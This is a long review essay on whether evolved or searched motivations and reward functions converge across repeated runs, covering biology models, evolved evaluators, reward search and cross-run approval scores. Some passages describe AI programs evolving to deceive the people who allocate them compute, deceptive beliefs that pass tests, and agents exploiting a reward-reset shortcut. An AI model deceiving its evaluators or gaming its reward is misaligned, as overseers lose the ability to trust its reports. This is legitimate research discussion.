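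Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, explained why the equilibria form a line. The number of dimensions in a set of equilibria equals the number of traits that can evolve independently minus the number of independent constraints that selection imposes. When they added a female version of the male trait, with its own optimum, the line remained because they had added one trait and one constraint. If males helped to raise the young, however, a female's choice of mate would affect how many she raised. Selection would then constrain the preference itself and reduce the line to a point.

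The feedback in this model comes from inheritance. Females who prefer long tails mate with long-tailed males, and their offspring tend to inherit both the preference and the tail. When female choice lengthens tails, it also strengthens the preference for long tails. Let G be the heritable variance in tail length and B the heritable covariance between tail length and preference. When average tail length increases by one unit, preference increases by B/G units. To stay in balance, preference needs to increase by only 1 + α units. If B/G exceeds 1 + α, preference increases by more than this, and the population accelerates away from the line, which biologists call runaway selection.

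Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection*, wrote the model in a form that makes the comparison with s and f exact. In each generation, a population's deviation from the line changes by the factor

1 − (1 + α)G/2ν² + B/2ν²

where ν² measures how tolerant females are of males who differ from their ideal. The second term acts as s and the third as f. With values that Uyeda and colleagues considered realistic, s is 0.066 and f is 0.042, so a deviation halves about every 29 generations and there is no runaway.

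That result assumes females prefer a particular tail length. If they instead prefer tails longer than the current average by some amount, Lande and Arnold's condition for runaway becomes B/G > α, which is much easier to meet. With the same genetic values, a deviation would double about every 20 generations. Two populations that started just on opposite sides of the line would evolve in opposite directions until extreme tails became too dangerous, extreme females failed to find mates, or a population went extinct.

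Even without runaway, runs can separate by drift. Uyeda and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of populations that started at the same point, under the same selection, and differed only in chance events. They counted a pair as substantially isolated when, by their calculations, a female was roughly no more than a fifth as likely to mate with a male she met from the other population as with one from her own. With 1,000 breeding individuals in each population, 9.1% of pairs were isolated by this measure after 2,000 generations and 44.5% after 10,000. With 5,000 individuals, only about 10% were isolated after 10,000 generations, because chance has less effect in larger populations. Many pairs drifted apart and later converged again.

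This is close to a direct test of the sceptic's worry, since the simulation records the preferences themselves and checks how one run's agents would respond to what the other run produced. But it covers only one kind of preference, which has no effect on fitness. When Uyeda and colleagues made preferences reduce fitness, the line shrank to an elongated cloud around a single point. If the reduction was very small, populations could still differ in tail length by nearly six times the standard deviation within a population. Larger reductions kept populations close together. So runs can end up with different preferences even when selection acts on those preferences, but only if selection is weak compared with chance.

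### Lock-in and early luck

In a 1989 economic model by W. Brian Arthur, a chance lead can become permanent. People choose between two competing technologies, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose half of the people naturally prefer technology A by 10 units, the other half prefer B by 10, and each earlier adopter makes a technology 1 unit more useful. People arrive in random order and follow their own taste until one technology leads by 11 adopters. From then on, even people who prefer the other technology choose the leader, so its lead can only grow. On average, one technology reaches that lead after 121 arrivals.

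The initial conditions are balanced, so chance alone determines the winner. But people's tastes don't change. Half of them would still prefer B if A and B had equal numbers of users, so Arthur's model locks in only behaviour. It would lock in values only if newcomers learned what to like from what they saw others use.

The Pólya urn is a simple model of that kind of learning. An urn holds one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the balls represent members of a group and the colours their values, each newcomer adopts the value of a randomly chosen existing member. The share of red balls settles in every run, but the level it settles at varies between runs and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Early draws matter most because each added ball changes the share less as the urn fills.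 If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the final share of red lies between about 43% and 57% in 95% of runs.

A small change in the rule alters this result. If the newcomer draws three balls, putting each back, and adds one of the majority colour, an urn that is 60% red has a 65% chance of gaining another red ball. Leads therefore tend to grow, and one colour eventually takes almost the whole urn. If the newcomer adds the minority colour instead, every run moves towards an even split. Conformity can thus lead runs to different stable states, while a preference for being different makes them converge. Groups of AI agents have also settled on different conventions in repeated experiments, though a convention can involve only behaviour, not values.

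### Norms that punishment protects

Punishment can lock in behaviour that harms the people who engage in it, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. A calculation simpler than their model shows the main idea. Suppose each person has 20 companions, anyone who follows a norm loses 2 units, and each companion who enforces it takes 0.5 units from anyone who breaks it. If a share q of companions enforce the norm, a person who breaks it loses 10q units, so people are better off following it when q is more than 0.2.

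Enforcement also burdens the enforcers, so each would do better to leave it to others. Boyd and Richerson addressed this by considering "moralistic" strategies, which punish both people who break the norm and people who fail to punish. Once such strategies are common, anyone who shirks does badly, and enforcement is only a small burden because hardly anyone needs punishing.

The calculation is the same whether the norm requires people to share meat or to bury a tenth of it. Whatever a group already enforces tends to persist, so the outcome depends on the initial level of enforcement and on which norm early luck carries past the threshold.

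People can obey a norm out of conviction or fear, and the model does not distinguish between them. If we also assume that children come to care about the norms they see adults enforce, arbitrary norms could become arbitrary values. Competition between groups could narrow the range of norms. Boyd and Richerson argued in 1990 that groups with more beneficial norms may outlast or outgrow the rest. Re-runs might then produce the same norms about sharing meat but different norms about dress, where one norm serves a group about as well as another.

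### Rewards with a moving target

Feedback may also act on the reward function. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) defines the best reward function for an agent as the one that gives it the greatest expected fitness when it learns from that reward in its environment. If only one agent learns, its environment stays the same, and evolution can approach a fixed best reward function. When agents evolve together, each agent's environment includes the others' behaviour, so the best reward function changes as they change. Abrantes and colleagues concluded that evolution then has no clear fixed point to move the reward function towards. For example, a fox's innate pleasure in chasing rabbits becomes less useful if rabbits evolve to run faster than foxes.

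A moving target can still move the same way in every run. If foxes and rabbits always become faster together, two runs may pass through the same sequence of reward functions. The runs will diverge only if small differences in behaviour change where the target goes next, and the argument does not establish that they do. The designer of a simulation can also avoid the problem by rewarding agents directly for the survival and reproduction of their genes, a reward that no animal receives from outside. Abrantes and colleagues did this, and the reward rule stayed fixed while the agents' behaviour changed.

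### AI systems that design their successors

AI systems that design later AI systems could change much more in one generation than animals do. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this process as a branching tree of programs. Each program has certain probabilities of producing various successors, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program. People decide how much computing resources to give each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness.

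Fitness need not rise in this model, since a program might design a worse successor, which might design an even worse one. A program's long-run success depends on how fast its whole line of descendants grows. In one of Harris's examples, every program has two equally likely successors, one slightly fitter than itself and one slightly less fit, and the steps halve in size each generation. The first program has a fitness of 1, and its descendants can approach 2, but any line that begins with the worse successor can never exceed 1. Harris's model has no random losses, so both branches always occur and the better one takes over. In a small population, chance could remove the better branch at the start, and fitness could then never exceed 1.

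Harris proved that fitness concentrates on the maximum reachable value under two conditions. Reachable fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself.

Suppose the limit is 2 and η is 0.1. The proof compares the growth rate of locked copies with fitness above 1.85 to that of all other programs. Programs with fitness of 1.85 or less grow at most 1.85-fold per generation. Fitter programs that are not locked send at least a tenth of their descendants into the locked group, so they contribute at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8-fold growth outside it. A locked line with fitness 1.9 therefore gains on everything outside the group by a factor of about 200 over 200 generations. The same reasoning applies to any threshold just below 2, so eventually almost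 every program has a fitness close to 2.

If fitness has no upper limit, programs with very low fitness can remain a large share of the population. This is because a new program may be so fit that its descendants far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and many of those descendants may be failures.

Convergence in fitness does not determine which programs achieve it or what aims they have. Every generation consists of new programs, and Harris noted that even the share of the population belonging to each line of descent may never stabilise. But selection does fix any trait that adds to fitness in every run. If people give more resources to programs that deceive them, and deception and real ability contribute separately to fitness, then under the same two conditions the population evolves towards the maximum of both. Harris suggested basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human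 judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving evaluators, although programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

Since the model tracks population shares without random variation, a re-run from the same first program gives the same result. A different first program may make a different set of programs reachable, with a different maximum fitness. Harris also left out communication between AI systems and any response by programs or people to each other's actions, so the rule that assigns fitness stays the same whatever the programs become. If AI systems could influence the people who allocate computing resources, the maximum might change, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that fitness converges.

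## Simulations in which motivation itself evolves

Motivation can evolve in a simulation if each agent inherits both a way of acting and a way of evaluating the results. The second, the evaluator, trains the first during the agent's life, much as the circuit behind a sweet tooth trains a child to like lollipops. Selection acts only on the resulting behaviour, so a researcher can run the process several times and check whether equally fit populations have inherited similar evaluators. The early studies had other aims, but one contains enough data for a reader to attempt this comparison.

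### Evaluators that escape selection

David Ackley and Michael Littman built such a simulation in the early 1990s for *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each agent inherited two neural networks, an action network that chose its moves and an evaluation network that rated its current situation. Learning made an agent more likely to repeat its last action if the rating rose, and less likely if it fell. Learning changed only the action network, and children inherited the networks their parents had been born with.

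Ackley and Littman let one successful population run far beyond their original time limit. To find out what selection was acting on, they compared how fast its genes changed with the rate for genes that had no function. A gene that changes more slowly than these presumably matters to survival. Early in the run, selection strongly conserved the genes that made agents rate plants highly. Later it conserved the genes that made newborn agents approach plants without learning to. The evaluation genes then mattered less and could drift. They called this shielding, because good inherited behaviour protects a poor evaluator from selection. The population eventually died out.

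That was a single history, and evaluation was easy because the evaluators received direct readings of the agent's health and energy, which also determined who died and who reproduced. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, removed these readings. Their agents lived alone in worlds with 16 possible states and four actions. Each state added −1, 0 or +1 to fitness, but an agent received only the state's number, written as four binary digits, with no information about fitness.

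The simulations used three worlds. In count-flip, each action flips one of the state's four digits. States with two 1s have a fitness of +1, those with three or four have −1, and the rest have 0. In mod-inc, an action adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the state's number, and fitness depends on the remainder when the number is divided by 3. In small-world, the rules for moving between states and for fitness are both fairly simple, but they do not match, so the best action is harder to work out than either rule.

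Batali and Grundy started each run with 60 agents whose networks had random weights, and they ran every combination of world and agent design ten times. One design, which I will call the direct design, worked much like Ackley and Littman's, with an evaluator that signaled to the action network whether to repeat its last action. In the predicting design, a network learned to predict the evaluator's output for each possible action, and the agent usually took the action with the highest prediction. The table gives average fitness in count-flip after 200 generations. An epoch is one visit to each of the 16 states.

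| Design | Fitness without learning | Fitness with 100 epochs of learning | Evaluator's correlation with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.685 | 0.598 | about 0.25 |
| Predicting | 0.771 | 0.699 | barely above 0 |

The predicting agents were fitter than the direct ones even though their evaluators carried almost no information about fitness. Their fitness came from inherited actions. Batali and Grundy confirmed how much agents relied on these by giving every newborn a random action or prediction network, so that only the evaluator could improve from one generation to the next. Fitness fell in both designs, more severely in the predicting one. But the predicting agents' evaluators became more accurate than before, because selection improves an evaluator when agents have to depend on it.

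Agents came to depend less on learning, even where it helped. In small-world, predicting agents from generation 400 performed better at birth than those from generation 20 did after 100 epochs of learning. This is an instance of the Baldwin effect, in which evolution gradually makes a learned behaviour innate. An accurate evaluator first makes improvement possible and then becomes less necessary, which is how Ackley and Littman's shielding could begin.

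Evaluators can also track fitness poorly because an inaccurate one sometimes trains the agent better. From state 12 of small-world, no action reaches a state with a fitness of +1, and two of the four lead to state 13, where fitness is −1. One direct agent's evaluator rated state 14, whose fitness is 0, at 0.745 out of 1. It therefore trained the agent to move from state 12 to state 14, avoiding the harm in state 13. An evaluator that matched fitness exactly would have rated state 14 above state 13, but the learning rule could not have used that difference because it treated every rating above 0.5 as a success and every other rating as a failure.

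### Did separate runs produce the same evaluator?

All of these figures are averages. A mean correlation of 0.25 could come from ten runs whose evaluators all sat near 0.25, or from five near 0.7 and five near −0.2. Even identical correlations with fitness would leave the question open. If two evaluators each have a correlation r with fitness, the correlation between the two can be as low as

2r² − 1

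For an r of 0.25, the lower limit is −0.875, so two equally accurate evaluators could disagree about almost everything. For an r of 0.7, about what the direct design reached in small-world, it is −0.02.

Batali and Grundy did not compare evaluators systematically between runs, but they printed the ratings that three individual agents from small-world gave to all 16 states. They described two of these evaluators, one from a direct agent and one from a predicting agent, as "almost identical". The two evaluators correlate with each other at about 0.98 and with fitness at about 0.71 and 0.72, and both overrate states 2, 10 and 14. If we treat each evaluator's highest-rated states as the world it would make, and the average state as the baseline, the cross-utility scores are about 0.92 in one direction and 0.99 in the other.

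Two populations with different random starts and somewhat different brains converged on the same distorted idea of what was good, probably because the distortion was easy to compute. Every state that both agents rated highly has an even number, and a network can tell that a number is even from its last binary digit.

The third agent, which had a different design, learned a model of how its actions changed the world, and its evaluator rated the states that the model predicted. The model always gave the first binary digit as 1, so the evaluator never received the states numbered below 8, and selection could not act on its ratings of them. The evaluator's ratings correlate at only about 0.46 with those of the direct agent. This is weak evidence about re-runs because the agents differed in design as well as in starting point, but it suggests that convergence depends on how an agent uses its evaluator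 as well as on the world it lives in.

Three agents are very few, and Batali and Grundy chose them to illustrate how evolved agents work. The evaluators in count-flip would be more informative, because selection constrained them less.

### Rewards chosen for the fitness they bring

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, expressed the idea of a best reward function for a learning agent as a formula. Let R be the set of reward functions the agent could have, and let h be the history it produces when it learns from reward function r in some environment. If F(h) is the fitness of that history, the optimal reward function is

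r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

where E is the average over possible environments and over luck within each of them. One member of R is the fitness-based reward, which pays the agent whenever its fitness goes up. By definition r* can do no worse than this, and because real learners are slow and imperfect, it can do much better.

Singh and colleagues' hungry-thirsty task takes place on a 6 × 6 grid with internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary between environments. Eating adds 1 to fitness and satisfies the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn for 75,000 steps. The best reward function was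 as follows.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent with this reward function gets more reward when it isn't thirsty, although water doesn't directly contribute to fitness. Many of the reward functions led to higher fitness than the best fitness-based one, and all of those penalized thirst when the agent was hungry. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and when avoiding thirst was too rewarding, agents stayed near the water and neglected to eat.

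Selection would closely constrain the reward function in this respect, but it may constrain other parts less. The best reward function gives an agent that isn't hungry more reward when it is thirsty than when it is not, which is hard to explain as a way of helping the agent. Agents in this task are so rarely not hungry that Singh and colleagues left those cases out when they calculated the penalty. For the same reason, the exact rewards in those cases may make little difference to fitness.

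The result of a re-run would depend on how many different reward functions came close to the best, which their analysis of thirst does not report. For each size of penalty, they plotted only the most successful reward function. The plot could therefore have a narrow peak even if many reward functions with the same penalty did nearly as well and differed in everything else.

The experiment also complicates the theory of harmless differences between reward functions, because selection can favour one of two functions that represent the same values if agents learn better with it. Adding the same number to every reward leaves the ranking of long-run behaviours unchanged, so the values stay the same. But agents with a positive reward for eating and zero for everything else did very poorly, while those with a slightly negative reward for everything else did much better. The agents started with estimates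 close to zero for every action, so when ordinary steps brought small losses, untried actions looked better than tried ones and the agents explored.

In a follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions for agents that get food by opening boxes. Any food in a box escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening. In one condition the boxes held food throughout the agent's life, and in the other they stayed empty for the first half. In both conditions, the best reward function favoured having a box half open over other hungry states. In the second condition, it led agents to open boxes for 10,000 steps before any held food, so they were ready when it arrived.

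These agents share a reward function but learn different values from it because the boxes are in different corners in different environments. One agent learns to value the route to the north-west corner, and another learns to value the route to the south-east.

In both studies, Singh and colleagues searched a fixed list of reward functions, so the outcome did not depend on a random starting population. A second search would find the same winner unless noise in the fitness estimates changed the ranking. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), by Scott Niekum, Andrew Barto and Lee Spector, used a search that does involve chance. They represented reward functions as small computer programs and bred the more successful ones, with random changes, over many generations. Some of the resulting reward functions helped agents learn faster than the reward that defined the task did.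 The researchers expected the method to be most useful when environments vary, when they change over time or when agents have short lives.

Evolving reward functions as programs makes it harder to count distinct outcomes. Two programs with very different code can compute the same reward function, so anyone comparing runs would have to compare the rewards the programs assign to each state.

### Two searched rewards and a shortcut

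*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) comes closest to counting near-winners. Its agents solve grid puzzles with doors, keys and boxes. They learn from a reward for finishing a puzzle and an inherited reward based on four needs. An agent relieves these needs by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or box. Each need h lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight w. The total drive is V = Σ w h², and the inherited reward at each step is the amount by which V falls. A reward function also specifies how much each event relieves its need and how fast the need grows back.

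Metoyer scored reward functions by agents' success rate, averaged over training on two puzzles. Metoyer sampled 120 reward functions at random and another 120 with an evolutionary search, which keeps shifting its sampling towards candidates that have done well. Metoyer then retested the top three from each search with fresh seeds. Five of the six scored between 0.587 and 0.632, and the sixth scored 0.497.

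The winners of the searches had quite different tastes. Metoyer's published weights and reliefs imply the following rewards for the first event of each kind, if it happens at the start of an episode.

| First event | Evolutionary search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Picking up | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Dropping | 0.24 | about −0.001 |
| Opening or closing | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first reward function rewards dropping an object more than anything else, while the second slightly penalizes it. In the final evaluation, with 20 seeds for each function, agents with the first scored 0.837 on one training puzzle and 0.349 on the other, and agents with the second scored 0.867 and 0.294. Neither gap supported Metoyer's advance prediction that the first function would do better. A selector with this much data could not have chosen reliably between the two, though this does not prove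 that they are equally good.

The two winners' scores diverged on a third puzzle that neither search had used, with 0.457 for the first and 0.298 for the second. This is underspecification in a reward function. The comparison is not a clean re-run, though, because Metoyer used a different method for each search and took only one winner from each.

Metoyer also tested the first reward function after adding a shortcut that had been absent from the search. This new action set all four needs to zero without penalty, so the agent received the full reward for reducing its drive in one step. The average score on one of the training puzzles fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of seeds that solved it fell from 20 of 20 to 4. Agents without any inherited reward had scored 0.286 on the same puzzle, so agents now did worse with the reward function than without it.

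Measured by their inherited reward alone, these agents did slightly better than before, averaging 0.637 per episode compared with 0.592 without the shortcut. But their learning had collapsed. Late in training they used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random, so it would be an exaggeration to call them addicted to it. An incentive to reset had always been implicit in the reward function, and selection could not remove it because no candidate ever had the chance to reset.

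Metoyer did not test the shortcut on the second winning reward function. Resetting at the start of an episode gives a reward equal to a quarter of the sum of the weights, which is 0.64 for the first function and about 0.17 for the second. Metoyer had predicted collapse for the first because this value was positive, and the same rule would predict collapse for the second. If that prediction is right, the two searches produced different preferences but the same weakness.

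### The same selection from different starting points

None of these studies separates the effects of initial conditions from those of chance events. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2024) comes close, for traits that influence learning. Its agents repeatedly choose between two options, one of which pays off 75% of the time and the other 25%, and must learn which is which. An agent's inherited parameters include separate learning rates for outcomes that are better or worse than expected, and a tendency to repeat or avoid recent choices regardless of their results.

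Hoxha and colleagues reported 100 simulations from each of five starting points. Each population had 1,000 agents and evolved for 200 generations. In every generation, the least accurate 5% left no descendants and the most accurate 5% left two each. An agent has a positivity bias if it learns more from good surprises than from bad ones. It perseveres if it tends to repeat its choices regardless of outcome.

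| Starting population | Runs ending with a positivity bias | Runs ending with perseveration |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters zero | 100% | 100% |
| Perseveration only | 100% | 100% |
| Neither bias | 100% | 64% |
| Positivity bias only | 100% | 0% |
| Random parameters | 100% | 36% |

Accuracy levelled off at about 80% from every starting point. The pressures fixed one trait, but the other depended on initial conditions and chance. Every run in the third row began from the same parameters, so the split between 64% and 36% must come from chance. The difference between the third and fourth rows comes from the initial conditions. One bias may partly substitute for the other, since both make an agent stick with an option after a disappointing result. If so, a population that already has a positivity bias would gain little from perseveration.

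The second row is less informative than it looks because those populations started with strong perseveration, which declined over the generations and might have disappeared if the simulations had continued. The table also counts only the direction of each bias, so two runs in the same column can differ considerably in strength.

The percentages are also rough. For the same basic environment, Hoxha and colleagues reported perseveration in 52% of runs in one place and 36% in another. Every percentage in their tables is a multiple of four, which would always happen with 25 runs but would be very unlikely with 100, so the real samples may have been smaller than they stated. With smaller samples, the contrast between 0% and 100% would still hold, but the one between 36% and 52% might not.

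Changing the environment had more predictable effects than changing the starting conditions. When the better option kept switching, perseveration did not evolve in any run. When it switched 31 times in 160 choices, the positivity bias disappeared too, and agents learned more from bad surprises. All the agents sought the same payoff throughout, so the differences were in how they pursued it. An inherited urge to repeat past choices resembles a taste for the familiar, but these agents never had to choose between the familiar and the payoff.

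### Beliefs that pass the test

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models AI systems that developers copy according to their test results. Each system holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test signal (its effect on the system's score) and a true value (its effect on the world). Selection acts only on the signal. A deceptive belief has a positive signal and a negative true value.

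In the simplest version, signals and true values follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. The share of deceptive beliefs in the initial pool is then

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

which is 25% when ρ is 0 and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. Half of all beliefs have a positive signal, so at a correlation of 0.8, about one in five of the beliefs that help a system pass the test is harmful.

Eicher ran each setting 50 times with different seeds. The final test score stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 across all correlations, but true value averaged −0.03 when the correlation was 0 and 0.40 when it was 1. Someone with only the test scores could not have distinguished a population that did no good from one that did as much good as the model allows.

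Differences between runs at the same setting matter more for the sceptic's worry. With no correlation, the standard deviation of final true value across runs was 0.12, about twice as large as with a perfect correlation. Eicher also reported that even at a correlation of 0.8, runs varied in which deceptive beliefs became fixed, meaning held by every system in the population. This version has no mutation, so a belief that drops out of the population can never return. The founding systems and early luck therefore largely determine which beliefs remain.

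In a second version, beliefs come in three clusters, and the useful and deceptive clusters have the same average signal. When the clusters were equally common, the final true value averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.125 across runs, so some populations ended up mildly beneficial and others mildly harmful under identical selection. Adding mutation raised test scores considerably, but with mutation, stronger selection slightly lowered true value.

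Eicher found one combination that helped without lowering scores: mutation, tests that adapted to common deceptive beliefs, and an evaluator whose judgement improved over time. Together, these raised true value by 0.12 and cut the share of deceptive beliefs by nearly 9 percentage points. The combination changed the pressures, and it worked partly because it made the signal a better guide to true value.

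Eicher's true value resembles the utility function of an outside judge, so the model shows how one judge's approval can vary between runs with equal scores. The systems have no motivations of their own, because each belief only has two numbers attached and no system ever uses its beliefs to choose between worlds.

### Measurements that remain to be made

Batali and Grundy's design could answer the question about evaluators with little extra work. Ten runs give 45 pairs, and a researcher would only need to correlate the two sets of 16 ratings in each pair. If the correlations in count-flip clustered near 1, then selection or the structure of the networks would have determined the evaluators, even though they barely track fitness. If the correlations varied widely, then runs with equal fitness would have evolved different motivations, as the theory allows. Repeating the runs from a single founding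 population, with only the mutations different, would separate the effects of initial conditions from those of chance.

The evaluators would also have to rate states that never arose during evolution. There are no such states in a world where agents visit all 16 states in every epoch, except for an agent like the one whose model never predicted anything below 8. Metoyer's unused puzzle and reset action are the only tests here of an evolved reward function in new conditions.

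A comparison of evaluators would still miss learned values, such as those of the agents whose boxes stood in different corners. To measure what agents would do with the world, an experimenter would have to let them learn, give them more options than they had before and record their choices.

Most of these designs also rule out the feedback between agents and their surroundings that the sceptic expected to make runs diverge. Batali and Grundy's agents live alone in worlds with fixed rules, as do those of Singh and colleagues and of Metoyer. Hoxha and colleagues' agents compete only through a ranking of their accuracy. Ackley and Littman's agents shared a world whose plants and predators responded to them, but Ackley and Littman analysed the long history of only one population. A full test would need several such populations, each living in an environment that its own ancestors had altered.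 It would also need to measure how each population's evaluators rate the worlds the others made.

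## How to test whether one run's agents would approve of another run's world

Batali and Grundy's evaluators rated single states. In the sceptic's toy test, the inhabitants of run 1 would rate the whole world that run 2 had made, but he could not yet see the test working. He expected silly non-answers, unmet prerequisites and type errors. (A type error results from giving a function the wrong kind of input, such as asking for the square root of a word.) He was also unsure whether such failures would be artefacts of a crude toy or reflect a problem that people would also face when judging a world made by minds unlike their own.

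### A verdict on a whole world

The cross-utility score needs a number for each world, and many toy agents have nothing that could supply one. An agent with only a policy picks actions without rating anything, and more than one reward function fits its choices. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, a survey on the forum LessWrong, starts from the related worry that most scenarios of AI catastrophe assume AI systems have goals, though it is unclear what a goal is or what pursuing one involves. If an experimenter assigns a utility function to an agent that has only a policy, the score may reflect only her own assumption.

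Agents that inherit an evaluator are easier to test, but the experimenter still has to turn their ratings of states into ratings of worlds. She could let run 1's agents live in run 2's world and add up the ratings they experience, but the total would depend on their skill as well as their approval. For example, if run 2's agents grew orchards behind gates, run 1 agents that had never learned to open gates would go hungry beside fruit that their evaluators rate highly. She could instead record what an observer would see along a fixed route through each world and have the evaluators rate the recordings. This removes the effect of skill but includes places where no agent would choose to go.

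Adding up experienced ratings can also mislead when the judge starts in different states in different worlds. Potential-based shaping adds the constant −Φ(s₀) to a total, which is harmless only if every path begins in the same state. If Φ is 8 in an orchard and 0 on bare ground, shaping takes 8 points off a world where the judge starts in an orchard and nothing off a baseline world where it starts on bare ground. Two agents who would behave identically everywhere could then score the same world differently. Starting the judge in surroundings that look the same in every world avoids this, provided Φ depends only on what the agent sees.

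Judges' values may also change while they judge. In the thread *What is the most significant way you have changed your mind*, one answer proposed that people come to value new things because they form new brain circuits to handle them, which then influence what they want. A visitor who keeps learning in run 2's world might therefore come to approve of it because living there changed her values. The experimenter should switch off learning for the main measurement, then repeat it with learning on. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the approval came from learning during the visit.

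These difficulties are mostly artefacts, since a designer can build agents with evaluators and fix a procedure for questioning them.

### Things that only one world contains

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes a problem that is harder to avoid through test design. An agent plans with an ontology, a model of what exists, and its goal may refer to things in that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent cannot plan towards it until it has settled what the goal now means. De Blanc considered a single agent that changes its model, but a judge from run 1 can face the same problem when it looks at run 2's world, even though its own model has not changed.

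The optimist in the LessWrong thread also gave an easier case. People have circuits for handling information about dogs because they needed to think about dogs. The optimist argued that these circuits would therefore lead them to object to a future without dogs, even if something "more optimal" had replaced the dogs. The absence of dogs causes no type error, because a world without dogs is simply one with zero dogs. The replacement is harder to judge, because the judge's values may imply nothing about it.

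A neural network returns a number for any input, which hides this trouble. One of Batali and Grundy's evaluators did so for states that it never received during evolution. An experimenter could report a range instead. Suppose a judge rates the baseline 0 and her own world 100, and 70% of run 2's world resembles situations that her ancestors met. If she rates that part 30 on average and the unfamiliar part could deserve anything from 0 to 100, the world's overall rating lies between 21 and 51, and the cross-utility score between 0.21 and 0.51. A wide range would accurately reflect the uncertainty. People would face the same uncertainty about a sufficiently strange world, so the difficulty is not an artefact of the toy model.

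### Values that refer to the judge

Some values refer to the agent that holds them, through a word like "my". *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) builds a simple version into learning agents. Each agent has a list of genes, called its genotype. Its reward is its own payoff plus h times the other player's payoff, where h is the share of positions at which their genes match. Agents with genotypes [1,1,1,1] and [1,1,1,0] have an h of 3/4. If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, it increases the agent's reward when hb is greater than c. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule.

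Rosseau and colleagues created 64 agents, one for each combination of six genes with two variants each. The agents could recognise individual opponents but could not see their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them exceeded c/b. Without the kinship term in their rewards, they all defected.

Suppose everyone in run 1 has the genotype [1,1,1,1], everyone in run 2 has [1,0,0,0], and the two populations are equally prosperous. Taken literally, the reward makes run 1's agents count prosperity in run 2 at a quarter of its value, so with an empty baseline the cross-utility score is 0.25. But "my kin" could also mean the relatives of whichever agent is being considered. Run 1's agents would then approve of any world where inhabitants' relatives do well, and the score would be 1. Human parents' love for their children is ambiguous in the same way, and improving the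 toy would not remove the ambiguity. The experimenter has to choose one reading beforehand or report both scores.

Under the literal reading, unrelated agents get credit for matching by coincidence. With two variants per gene, they match at half of all positions on average, so they get half credit. With ten variants, they would get a tenth. Counting only matches inherited from a common ancestor would remove this artefact.

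Kinship also means that approval between runs may not divide them into separate groups. Take the genotypes A = 111111, B = 001111 and C = 111100. A matches both B and C at four of the six positions, but B and C match each other at only two. If c/b is 1/2, A cooperates with both, while B and C defect against each other. Rosseau and colleagues regarded such relationships as an advantage of their method over fixed teams. Anyone comparing many runs therefore has reason to keep every pairwise score instead of dividing the runs into groups.

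### A common scale

One population's evaluators might produce ratings between 0 and 1 and another's between −500 and 500, so an experimenter cannot compare raw ratings. The cross-utility score removes such differences of scale. With many runs it needs two labels, i for the judges' run and j for the run that made the world, while W_0 is still the baseline:

C_ij = (U_i(W_j) − U_i(W_0)) / (U_i(W_i) − U_i(W_0))

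Suppose a judge who maximises expected utility can choose between run j's world for certain and a gamble that gives her own run's world with probability p and the baseline otherwise. When the score C_ij lies between 0 and 1, it is the value of p at which she is indifferent. A score of 0.10 means that she would prefer the gamble if it gave her more than a 10% chance of her own run's world.

The formula gives misleading scores when judges barely prefer their own world to the baseline. If they rate the baseline 20, their own world 21 and the other world 26, the score is 6, mostly because the denominator is so small. If they rate their own world below the baseline, the denominator is negative and the score is meaningless. Both cases are plausible, because selection does not require a population to make a world that its evaluators rate highly. For such runs, the experimenter should report the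 raw ratings and leave the scores out of the averages.

### The nearest existing method

Researchers at Google DeepMind already score agents by one another's objectives. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) evolve a population of reward functions, which a language model writes as short programs. Each reward function is paired with a policy that an agent learned by trying to earn that reward. In each generation, the system tests every policy under every reward and records the average return of policy i under reward j as entry F[i, j] of a matrix.

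Since rewards can have very different scales, Bolouri and colleagues rescale each column so that the worst policy in the population gets 0 and the best gets 1. A policy's row of rescaled scores is then its profile. Their measure of behavioural diversity is the average, over all pairs of policies, of

1 − (f_i · f_j) / (|f_i| |f_j|)

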